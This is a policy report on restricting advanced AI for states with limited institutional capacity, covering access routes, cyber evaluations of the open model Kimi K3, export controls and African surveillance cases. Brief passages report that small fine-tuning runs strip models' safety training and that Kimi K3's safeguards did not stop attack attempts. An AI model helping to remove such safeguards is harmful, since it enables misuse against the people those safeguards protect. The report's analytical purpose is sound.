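# Controlling access to advanced AI for states with limited capacity

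## Which states have limited capacity, and why does it matter for AI?

The few countries and companies that produce the most capable AI and the specialised chips it runs on decide which foreign governments and customers can have them, and on what terms. The best-known restrictions are American limits on chip sales to China, a strong state and a rival. States whose courts, regulators, customs services or cyber defences work badly present a different problem. Such a government may use advanced AI against its own people with nobody able to stop it. It may also be unable to stop a smuggler, an armed group or a foreign hacker from doing harm with AI. Policymakers then have to ask whether outsiders should limit what reaches these countries, which limits would work, and how much those limits would harm people who could benefit greatly from the technology.

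"Advanced AI" here means mainly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the computing power that runs them.

### What state capacity means

State capacity is a government's ability to make, apply and enforce rules. A state has limited capacity if its institutions cannot reliably do all three.

Making a rule is usually easier than applying or enforcing it. For example, a legislature and a few competent drafters can, within a month, produce a law that bans reselling AI chips without a permit. To apply the law, the government needs an office that handles permit applications, staff who can tell a gaming card from a data-centre processor, and customs officers who open crates. Enforcement also requires investigators, prosecutors, and judges whom the reseller cannot bribe.

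The best evidence of this gap comes from an older field, the control of trade in goods useful for nuclear and other weapons. *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) scored 200 countries and territories on how well they control such trade. Together they earned 63 percent of the available points for legislation but only 42 percent for enforcement.

Wealthier states tend to have more capacity, but not always. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank methodology paper, cites research finding that extra public health spending reduced child mortality only where governance was strong. In the trade-control ranking, Kuwait (110th) and Oman (143rd) rank below Malawi (88th), one of the poorest countries in the world. Population is no better a guide, since Latvia, with fewer than two million people, ranks 6th and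 Nigeria, with more than 200 million, ranks 130th. Democracy doesn't guarantee capacity either. Uruguay, a long-established democracy, earns 78 of 200 points for its trade-control legislation, while the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, earns 200.

State capacity can be very uneven, as it is in North Korea. The country is very poor, and Albright and colleagues rank it last of the 200, with a score below zero, but it runs formidable police and hacking services. Adler (2025), in *By the Numbers*, a newsletter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that Google counted at least 57 state-backed hacking groups using AI, including North Korean ones. The count doesn't measure how skilled those groups are, but it means North Korea is among the states already using AI for attack, so a state with weak institutions is not necessarily harmless.

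### Three problems

Limited capacity matters for AI in three separate ways, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

**The government itself misuses AI.** In this case, the state lacks institutions that restrain rulers, such as independent courts, auditors and a parliament that can demand answers, though its security services may work well. Surveillance systems in Africa are the most discussed example. Misuse can also begin without bad intent. In a 2026 column carried by Zawya, Hilda Barasa of the Tony Blair Institute describes African governments that buy AI systems they cannot audit and do not fully understand, for uses ranging from tax collection and social programmes to security. If such a system wrongly cuts off a family's benefits or flags the wrong man to the police, the ministry may be unable to explain to a court what happened.

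**The government cannot control what others do on its territory.** Even if its officials are honest, they cannot stop a trading company from importing restricted hardware and sending it on. Albright and colleagues describe how buyers for Iran or North Korea get weapons-related goods this way. The buyers set up in a "safe haven" country that has weak controls but trades normally with the United States or Germany. They name a false end user, ship the goods through, and route the payment through another weakly supervised country. Only 76 countries have export-control laws as comprehensive as the index requires, so buyers have many countries to choose from. The same method could be used to obtain processors for AI.

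**The government cannot defend itself against other people's AI.** The *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, found active national computer incident response teams in 139 of 194 countries. These teams handle serious intrusions into organizations such as power companies and health ministries. The other 55 countries have no active team. Refusing to sell AI to such a country does not make it safer, because the attackers are elsewhere, and it may make the country less safe if its defenders needed the same tools.

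Many states have all three problems at once. A supplier may then need a government's help to stop smugglers while also wanting to keep its product away from that government, for fear that a repressive interior ministry will use it.

### How to measure it, and what the measures miss

No published index measures a state's capacity to govern AI misuse in the sense needed here. Analysts instead borrow measures from neighbouring fields, and three are common.

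The broadest measure is the World Bank's indicator of government effectiveness, one of six governance indicators that the Bank publishes for over 200 economies. It combines perceptions of public services, the civil service, policymaking and the credibility of the government's decisions. The Bank builds the six indicators from 35 existing sources, including household surveys, surveys of firms and ratings by experts. Most come from other organisations, but a few are the Bank's own, such as its Enterprise Surveys. Jiang and colleagues tested whether any one source drives the results by leaving each out in turn, and the scores hardly changed (correlations of 0.96 or higher). They acknowledge, however, that ideology, expectations and recent events can all influence perceptions. They also warn against using the indicators to diagnose a particular institution, so a chip exporter can learn very little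 from a country's good score about how well customs works at a given port.

If a government misuses AI, a high score on the effectiveness indicator can mean more harm, because an efficient civil service can run an efficient surveillance programme. Two of the Bank's other indicators are more relevant to this risk: voice and accountability, which covers elections, oversight bodies and the media, and rule of law, which covers the courts and the police.

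The Bank's scores can at least help to separate capacity from wealth. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US aid agency, compares each candidate country with the median of others at a similar income. For the 2023 fiscal year, the median on control of corruption in one income band was −0.47. MCC therefore added 0.47 to every score in that band, which raised Algeria's from −0.61 to −0.14. Algeria was still below the median for its band, but by much less than when compared with the whole world.

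ITU's index looks at cybersecurity alone. Governments answer 83 questions with yes, partly or no, and attach evidence such as a web link or a document. ITU weights the answers into a score out of 100 across five areas (law, technical measures, organisation, training and cooperation) and sorts countries into five tiers. The index records commitment, and ITU states that it does not measure the quality or impact of what countries do. ITU staff also found that many countries had joined international cybersecurity agreements without their own designated contact officials knowing, which suggests that signing a rule does not always mean applying it. Scores are also less reliable for countries that did not take part. According to ITU's *GCIv5 Report FAQs* (2024), ITU used desk research to score countries that neither answered the questionnaire nor commented on a draft.

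Of the three, the Peddling Peril Index is the most relevant to smuggled hardware. Albright and colleagues score countries out of 1,300 points on 104 indicators, giving the most weight to enforcement and to blocking the finance behind illicit deals, at 400 points each. But they built the index around nuclear and other strategic goods, using information gathered in 2022 and 2023. A country could score well without knowing who rents computing power in its data centres.

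It also mixes inability with unwillingness. Russia scores 188 of 200 points for legislation and 155 of 200 for monitoring its trade, but −105 for enforcement. A government with such strong laws and monitoring could presumably enforce much more than it does. China shows a milder version of the pattern, with 197 for legislation and 58 of 400 for enforcement, so it would be a mistake to count either country as a limited-capacity state.

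Put side by side, the two specialised indices disagree badly about some countries:

| Country | ITU cybersecurity tier (score out of 100) | Peddling Peril rank (of 200) | Peddling Peril points (of 1,300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 1 (95–100) | 172 | 294 |
| Rwanda | 1 (95–100) | 147 | 392 |
| Latvia | 3 (55–85) | 6 | 1,037 |
| New Zealand | 3 (55–85) | 23 | 985 |
| Libya | 3 (55–85) | 192 | 130 |
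| Iran | 3 (55–85) | 198 | 24 |
| North Korea | 5 (0–20) | 200 | −188 |

Some of the differences between capacity measures are real. Tanzania, for example, has put much more effort into cybersecurity law and institutions than into trade controls. Other differences are surely artefacts of measurement, since few people choosing a site for a sensitive data centre would regard New Zealand and Libya as equals. Either way, a single list of "limited-capacity states" would be a poor basis for policy, because the capacity that matters depends on the risk. Export enforcement matters for preventing chip diversion and incident response matters for handling attacks on hospitals, and different countries may be weak in each.

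### Five things that suppliers can control

Advanced AI reaches a country in several forms, and they differ in how much hold the supplier keeps after delivery.

Because chips are physical objects, officials can count them, list them and stop them at a border. Once the chips are in a foreign warehouse, though, the seller depends largely on the local authorities to know whether they stay there, and those authorities may lack the capacity to check.

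Remote compute is computing power that a customer rents and uses over the internet. The chips stay in a data centre, possibly on another continent. No hardware enters the customer's country, so customs has nothing to inspect. The data centre's owner can still ask who the customer is and can switch the service off.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run the model without its developer. Because weights are files, a developer cannot take back a copy once someone else has it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer has no chance to refuse access. Serving a large model to many users still requires a lot of computing power, so controls on chips and remote compute have some effect even when the weights are already out.

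With hosted access, the model stays on its provider's computers. The user sends a request and receives an answer. Because every request passes through the provider's systems, the provider can watch for abuse, set limits or close a user's account.

Finished applications are products with AI inside them, such as a face-recognition system for a city's cameras or software that picks out suspicious tax returns. The buyer may not know whose model the product contains. The company that installs and maintains the product often has more practical influence over its use than the model's developer.

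Different countries can control different layers of a state's digital technology. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (Jani, 2026), a survey of Africa's digital economy, finds that Chinese firms lead in building and financing infrastructure, while American firms dominate applications and operating systems. A US rule may therefore strongly affect one layer and barely affect another.

### Export control and usage control

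Governments and companies can pull these levers before delivery or after it.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) defines an export control as a legal rule that restricts the transfer of goods, technology or services across a border. Exporters usually have to obtain a licence before making such a transfer. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs most such controls, restricted exports of advanced chips to China, so American companies needed the government's permission before shipping them there. Export controls can also cover intangible things. *Export Controls Beyond Security* describes a BIS rule of January 2025 that widened worldwide controls on AI chips and also covered model weights. That rule is an example of what such controls can include, not a guide to current law.

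Export controls cover more than exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2025 Annual Report* also refers to reexports and in-country transfers. A reexport happens when a distributor in one foreign country sells an item to a buyer in another. An in-country transfer happens when an item changes hands without leaving the country. Both matter a great deal where local enforcement is weak, because that is where goods are diverted.

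A usage control limits what someone may do with AI after getting access to it. Suppose an interior ministry subscribes to a hosted model under terms that forbid tracking journalists. The provider notices requests that break this rule and closes the account. This doesn't involve customs officers, and it can happen even if the ministry passed every check when it signed up.

The two overlap because an exporting government can attach conditions about use to a licence. Many countries also have a catch-all clause, which lets officials require a licence for an item on no control list because of how the buyer intends to use it. The European Union's dual-use regulation has such a clause for unlisted cyber-surveillance products that could be used for internal repression. Albright and colleagues note that many countries with catch-all clauses have little experience of using them, so even supplier countries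 have limited capacity.

### A label that some people reject

Analysts use the term "limited-capacity state", but no major body of export law uses it as a category. The main international arrangements are four groups of supplier states that agree on which sensitive goods to control. They do not single out countries in this way, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) calls their controls "country-agnostic". American rules do name countries, but for other reasons. Country Group D:5, for instance, lists states under a US arms embargo, so it includes China and Russia as well as several fragile states.

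The nearest thing to a legal test of capacity was a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2007 but never made final. It would have created a class of "destinations of diversion concern", aimed at trading hubs that had served the Pakistani nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan and lacked export-control laws. The criteria, which Albright and colleagues reprint in lightly edited form, include inadequate controls and an "inability or unwillingness" to stop diversion. By their account, the department didn't need to finalize the rule because the countries concerned created control systems once they saw the draft. If that is right, some capacity depends on incentives, and a government can acquire it fairly quickly when its trade is at stake. Courts and police forces are unlikely to improve as quickly.

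Jani's research in Kenya concerns digital sovereignty, the hope that a country can control its own technology. He argues that talk of missing skills and capacity puts the blame in the wrong place. He says Kenya trains people in AI and data science, but they end up in the lower-paid parts of an industry whose platforms, capital and infrastructure belong to foreigners. He suggests that the problem for African countries may be less a lack of capacity than a global system that limits what their capacity can achieve. Barasa is closer to the conventional view, since she wants governments to invest in their own expertise, but she also insists that the gap is political, not technical.

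The objection is strong when the label is used carelessly, as when a foreign ministry grades countries from a distance and treats the grade as a national trait. It is weaker against the narrow claim that a particular customs office cannot inspect a particular kind of cargo, because the truth of that claim doesn't depend on who is to blame. Jani's argument is strongest when applied to the remedy. If dependence on foreign suppliers is part of what keeps institutions weak, then controls that leave every decision with those suppliers could entrench the weakness that justified them.

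## How can such a state obtain advanced AI?

A government with weak institutions can still open an account with an AI company, download a model or sign a contract with a vendor. The table lists six routes, roughly from easiest to hardest for a state that has some money, few specialist engineers and no AI industry. Criminal and armed groups on the state's territory can also use most of these routes.

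| Route | Main cost | Skills needed | Who can refuse | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Subscription or fee per use | Writing requests; basic programming for heavy use | The provider and its government | Account, payment and usage records |
| Open-weight download | Nothing for the files; hardware to run them | Server administration for small models, specialists for the largest | The developer, but only before release | A download log at most |
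| Rented compute | Hourly rent | Engineers who can run a model across several servers | The data centre's owner and its government | Contract, payments, volume of use |
| Complete system from a vendor | Purchase, maintenance, often a loan | Few, since the vendor installs it | The vendor, its government, makers of key parts | Tender, loan papers, visible equipment |
| Imported chips | Servers, building, power, cooling | Data-centre engineers | Manufacturers, dealers, exporting governments | Shipping papers, serial numbers |
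| Stolen weights | A hacking team or a bribed insider | Expert intrusion, then the skills to run the model | Nobody, if the theft succeeds | Intrusion logs, a very large outgoing transfer |

The order is not strict. A ministry that can't configure a server may find a vendor's system easier than a download because the vendor handles the setup. But buying a system takes a budget and usually months of negotiation, while a download takes a day or two.

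### Hosted access

An official with a payment card can start using a hosted model the same day, if the provider serves the country. Even demanding work is cheap. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65 with the best public model of early 2026, although no public model had finished the attack at that point.

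The drawback for the user is that the provider keeps control. In June 2026, a US licensing order led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide. Usage records can also expose a customer. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool for espionage. The records helped to stop the campaign, but only after the group had targeted roughly thirty organisations and broken into a few of them.

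A government that American companies turn away can try a Chinese company. Its use of the AI would still leave records, but the company would hold them under Beijing's jurisdiction, where American investigators would have little hope of seeing them.

### Downloading an open-weight model

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Most are small or are variants of other models. The most important recent release for this question is Kimi K3, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which takes about a day and a half at 100 megabits per second.

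The licence is not a major obstacle. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out AI chips, reads it as permitting research, internal use and fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples), with extra conditions for very large commercial products. Those conditions would hardly affect a ministry running the model for its own staff, and a ministry that wanted to break them could do so in private.

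Once Moonshot published its model's weights, it could no longer refuse anyone access. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, a developer that publishes weights can also no longer improve the safeguards on copies already downloaded. Hugging Face may have a record of the first download, but not of a copy that someone later carries across a border on a disk.

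Some safeguards are part of the model itself, because developers train models to decline harmful requests. A downloaded model includes these safeguards, but users can remove them. Gomes cites work by AISI in which a few dozen training examples removed them within minutes. He also points out that hosted models are vulnerable. In a 2024 experiment, researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of one of its hosted models with ten examples, for less than 20 US cents. OpenAI can change or close that service, but nobody can do the same for weights on a private server.

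For many purposes a state doesn't need the largest model. Gomes notes that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on consumer hardware, and that countries without AI chips can run smaller models on conventional servers and adapt them to local needs. This helps a health ministry that wants a model in a language the big companies neglect, but an interior ministry can use and adapt these models just as easily.

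### What Kimi K3 can do

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the best public evidence on what a freely available model adds to an attacker's abilities. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, after Moonshot launched the model as a hosted service but before the company published its weights.

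They used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and must turn it into a working attack, in stages from causing a crash to running the attacker's own code on the victim's machine (arbitrary code execution). The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about twenty machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the institutes estimate that a human expert would need about twenty hours to complete it.

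| | GLM-5.2 (previous best open model) | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network, out of 10 attempts | not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The 76 percent average comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The zero for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

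On these figures, Kimi K3 is far behind the best closed models. It never completed the most serious kind of exploit, which they completed about half the time. But the institutes switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, and the public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For a hacker with an ordinary account, the practical gap is therefore smaller than the one in the table, though the institutes did not measure how much smaller.

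The numbers are also rough. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench. One success in ten attempts at the simulated network is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to above 40 percent. The network was also easier than many real ones because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built path to the goal.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directs it and gives it initial access. ITU's count of 55 countries without an active incident response team suggests that weak defences are common in states with limited capacity. A model that fails against Chrome may still succeed against a provincial tax office with unpatched software. The test had no defenders, which is unrealistic for a large bank but less so for an office like this.

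Moonshot has since released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and says it removed cyber-related material from the training data. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that, by the company's figures, the model scored 81.0 percent on an internal cyber benchmark, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precautions. The released model still beat its predecessor, and nobody outside the company has verified the results. If the figures are right, filtering the data slowed the growth of the model's hacking ability but did not stop it.

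### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap is usually expressed as the time since a closed model reached the level that the best open model has now. In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, using an index that combines many tests of general ability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the lag had widened slightly since October 2025.

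For cyber abilities alone, AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, matched a closed model from February on short tasks that each test one skill, but only matched one from November 2025 in long network exercises. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests. But AISI warned that the result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026.

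Open-weight models apparently had not caught up by October. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis by Barry, found that the leading open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't prove that the gap has grown again, but it is evidence against the idea that the gap is steadily closing.

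Open-weight models look closer to closed models in general ability. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Developers may have had equally good unreleased models even earlier.

All of these figures may be slightly unreliable. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that outside companies sometimes host open models badly, which lowers the models' scores and could make the gap look larger than it is.

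A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. The four-month lag that Epoch AI measured corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. When the frontier advances in jumps, a model a few months behind can still lack the one ability that matters, as Kimi K3 lacked code execution. Still, a supplier that withholds a closed model from a government should expect a model of similar general ability to be free to download within a year, provided that someone keeps publishing such models.

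### What it costs to run one

Kimi K3's weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, called parameters. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a widely used data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone would take ten H200s.

The actual download is slightly bigger, at 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot AI released the weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, but the files are probably bigger because the format also stores scaling factors and parts of the model use a higher precision. That raises the minimum to twelve chips (1,560 ÷ 141 ≈ 11.1). Since these chips usually come in servers of eight, the operator needs two servers. Their sixteen chips have about 2.26 terabytes of memory, which leaves 0.7 terabytes for the working data that builds up as the model answers requests.

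There is no easy way to shrink this. Only 104 billion of the parameters are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word), which reduces computation. But the active set changes from token to token, so the whole model has to stay in memory. Compressing the weights to 4 bits, the usual way to fit a large model onto less hardware, won't help because Moonshot has already done it.

Two servers are the minimum. Yotta Labs (2026), another seller of AI computing, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, presumably for a service with many simultaneous users. A security agency with a few dozen analysts could manage with fewer if it accepted slow answers. Newer chips with more memory also reduce the number needed. The model's page in Dell's catalogue (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*) lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible.

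Rental prices vary, but at an assumed $3 per chip per hour, renting 16 chips all year would cost about $420,000, and 64 chips about $1.7 million. A state that owned the two servers would pay for electricity instead. Each draws around 10 kilowatts at full load, so with cooling the pair might need 30 kilowatts, which would cost about $50,000 a year at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even a poor country could easily supply that much power, but it might not be able to do so without interruption, so the operator would probably need batteries and a generator.

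Staff are likely to be the tighter limit. A handful of good engineers can split a model across servers, replace failed parts and keep the software current. That is far fewer people than an honest customs service needs, and a government that pays well can hire them abroad. A state may therefore be able to operate a powerful model even if it can't regulate one.

For occasional use, it is even cheaper to pay a company that already hosts an open model. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a network-attack run of 100 million tokens would cost roughly $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. DeepSeek's model got less far in the exercise, so the $1.19 did not buy an equal result. But on tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek's model still cost far less,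 at $0.28 per task compared with $12.50. Prices per token can also mislead. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* reports that Kimi K3 uses far more tokens than its American rivals, which reduces its price advantage.

Under this kind of hosting, a provider can again refuse customers. But when many companies host the same weights, a customer rejected by one can go to another.

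### Rented compute

Few countries have suitable chips to rent at home. Gomes cites a 2024 survey by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins that found public cloud regions (clusters of data centres open to any customer) in only 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with AI-capable chips. China and the United States together had 49 regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. Most limited-capacity states would therefore have to rent chips abroad, under another country's law.

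Renting capacity in a data centre suits a state with an unreliable grid, since the data centre's owner is responsible for the power supply. But the state could lose access if the owner's government blacklists it.

Renting chips in a data centre leaves less of a record than hosted access does. The data-centre owner normally knows who signed the contract, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but doesn't normally see what the customer asks the model. If the contract is in the name of a shell company, the owner may not know who the real customer is.

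### Buying a complete system

A vendor can deliver cameras, servers, software and training in one contract, which suits a government that lacks the engineers for the previous routes. Jani found that Chinese companies lead in building and financing Africa's digital infrastructure, so they are well placed to offer such contracts. The price depends on the size of the system, and a loan from the vendor's home country can let the government pay later.

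These deals are hard to hide. They usually involve a tender or a loan agreement, foreign technicians arrive, and cameras go up on poles. Outsiders may still not learn what the software does with the data.

The vendor's influence after delivery depends on the product's design. A face-recognition product that runs entirely on local servers will keep working for years after the vendor leaves, but one that sends each image to a hosted model will stop working when the vendor cuts the connection.

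### Importing chips

Owning chips gives a state the most independence of any lawful route. The state can run any open model, nobody else can see how it uses the models, and no foreign provider can close its account. But a single eight-chip server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the building, cooling and spare parts, and the US government can block sales of the best chips to many buyers.

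Some buyers who are refused turn to smugglers. Gomes describes a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. US authorities broke it up. Smuggled chips are perhaps more likely to pass through a limited-capacity state than to stay there, because using them requires a working data centre, while diverting them requires only a trading company and inattentive customs officers.

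Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, and a state with limited capacity is unlikely to acquire that many unnoticed. Running Kimi K3 takes only sixteen chips, which fit in one or two racks. Export controls that work well against training are much less likely to catch a purchase of that size.

### Stealing weights

Theft is the only one of the six routes that could give a state its own copy of a closed frontier model. It requires either skilled hackers who can break into a company that expects to be attacked or an insider willing to copy the files. Among states with otherwise poor institutions, North Korea is the obvious candidate because its hacking services are strong.

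A model's size makes it somewhat harder to steal. Copying a model as large as Kimi K3 over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about three and a half hours at full speed, and a company monitoring its outgoing traffic might notice. A thief could send the files more slowly, but would run a greater risk of being discovered before finishing. The thief would then need the same servers and engineers as anyone else, and would have to get an unfamiliar model running without its developer's software or help.

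Distillation is a less direct form of copying, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The White House claimed that Moonshot built Kimi K3 partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, but Semafor notes that some AI experts are sceptical. Distillation requires a great many accounts rather than a break-in, but it also requires a competent developer with chips for training. Most limited-capacity states therefore cannot do it themselves, though they benefit if the resulting model is published openly.

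Most such states have little reason to steal closed models, because comparable open models follow within months. The exception is a state that wants an ability open models still lack, such as reliable code execution.

### China as a supplier, and its plans for limits

China is a possible supplier on almost every route. Its companies publish the strongest open models, sell hosted access, build data centres abroad and make AI chips, of which Huawei's Ascend line is the best known. If the United States refuses to supply a government, China's policy may therefore matter more to that government than any American rule.

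In mid-2026, Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exporting its best models. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries formally proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, 23 of which concern AI. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the proposal would ban the export of six of these AI technologies and require a licence for the other seventeen.

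The licence requirement would cover a large model's core technology, including its weights, if the model meets any of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ calculations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's leading models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes the third condition as a top-ten ranking on measures such as performance and usage. Kimi K3 would qualify because it has 2.8 trillion parameters. Separate entries would ban exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", both categories that the state considers sensitive.

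The exceptions are wide. etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026), a report from a Hong Kong news service, sets out the commerce ministry's explanation:

- Hosted access, whether through an app, a website or a direct software connection, would fall outside the rules, as would small models that run on a user's own device.
- Technology already in the public domain would stay uncontrolled, and new open-source releases would receive automatic licences.
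- Installing a covered model abroad would count as an export, with automatic licences possible where it runs on the Chinese company's own cloud.
- Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China initiated, would get easier terms for some kinds of cooperation.

So the draft would leave the two easiest routes largely open. For a limited-capacity state, it would mainly affect deals in which a Chinese company installs a top model on the government's own servers. Beijing could approve such deals for friendly governments and deny them to others. A ministry that grants licences automatically can also stop doing so without a new law.

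Since 16 October, one part of the rules has required companies to register exports of the listed technologies beforehand, including when they license model weights for use abroad. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets the registration as a way for Beijing to collect data before it decides what to license. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The catalogue itself was still a draft in mid-November, after the public comment period had closed.

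If China stopped publishing its best models, states that depend on open models would lose less than its lead suggests. Raschka's comparison puts the strongest American open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the closed frontier in December 2026, about three months further behind than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. These states would fall further behind the frontier, but they would keep every model they had already downloaded.

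## What misuse is documented, and does weak capacity limit it?

Some limited-capacity governments have used AI-equipped systems against their own citizens, and Uganda is the clearest case. There is much less public evidence that such governments use AI to hack or to spread propaganda abroad. Most known cases of AI use for those purposes have been traced to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, which have strong hacking and propaganda services regardless of how well their other institutions work.

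| Kind of misuse | Best-documented example | Who did it | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | Use of Huawei cameras to find people after protests in 2020 | Ugandan police | Strong that it happened, since the police confirmed it; weak on how much the AI contributed |
| Influence operations | A fake research centre with real employees in Latin America | Operators in Russia | Strong on method, weaker on effect |
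| AI-aided weapons | Attack drones used in Libya in 2020 | Forces of the Tripoli government | Strong that the drones were there, weak that they chose targets themselves |
| Crime from poorly policed territory | Romance and "recovery" scams run from Cambodia | Criminal networks | Strong that they used AI, weak on losses |
| Hacking | The GTG-1002 espionage campaign | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Fairly strong, but mostly from one company |

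Most of the evidence on AI misuse in influence operations, online crime and hacking comes from AI companies, which can read what their own users type. They can't see what people do with downloaded models, and they choose which cases to publish. So the shortage of published cases from states with limited capacity is only weak evidence that misuse is rare there.

### Surveillance of a government's own citizens

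Huawei sells "safe city" systems, which connect street cameras to a police command centre and often include software that recognises faces and number plates. Jili (2025) reports in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* that sixteen African governments use Huawei surveillance technology in their everyday operations.

An older count, in Shinn's *Huawei and African Safe Cities* (2019), also comes to sixteen, but it covers African countries that had signed memoranda of understanding with Huawei, including Ghana, South Africa, Botswana, Ethiopia, Cameroon and Egypt. A memorandum could cover anything from noise sensors to social media monitoring, and signing one doesn't prove that anyone installed a camera. Neither count measures how many governments have used the systems against opponents.

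Huawei's customers are not all autocracies. CSIS's *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* found that 71 percent of the company's agreements worldwide were in countries that the monitoring group Freedom House rated "partly free" or "not free". More than half of all countries had one of those ratings in the same period, so the figure partly reflects how common the ratings were. Jili cites research finding that a country's regime type is a poor predictor of whether it buys and uses this technology.

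The most detailed recent research is a March 2026 report from the Institute of Development Studies in Britain. It covers eleven African countries, only six of which were on the 2019 list. CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent*, an interview with the report's co-editor Wairagala Wakabi, gives the main findings. The eleven governments have spent more than $2 billion on Chinese-built systems, including over $470 million in Nigeria, $456 million in Mauritius and $219 million in Kenya. Wakabi says Uganda and Zimbabwe use the systems to identify activists, opposition leaders and protesters, and keep monitoring them after protests end.

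The evidence for other countries is weaker. In Mozambique, the authorities have reportedly put cameras in areas where the opposition is strong. This is suspicious but could have an ordinary explanation if those areas are also crowded cities. Wakabi also points out that Senegal and Zambia spent heavily despite facing little terrorism, which casts doubt on their stated reasons but doesn't show what they did with the cameras. He runs an organisation that campaigns for regulation of surveillance, and Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* notes that the Open Society Foundation paid for the research. Neither fact makes the findings wrong, but both make confirmation from the governments especially valuable.

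Uganda's police bought a $126 million Huawei camera system, which they said would reduce violent crime. Biryabarema reported in *Uganda's cash-strapped cops spend $126 million on CCTV from Huawei* that opposition leaders thought the police were too corrupt and overburdened to use the footage against criminals, and feared they would use it against demonstrators before the 2021 election. In late 2020, the arrest of two presidential candidates set off protests. A Quartz article in the AI Incident Database reports that the police confirmed using the cameras to track down some of the more than 836 suspects they had arrested. The police did not say how many, or whether they found them with face-recognition software or by watching the video. Some of the suspects may also have committed real crimes during the unrest.

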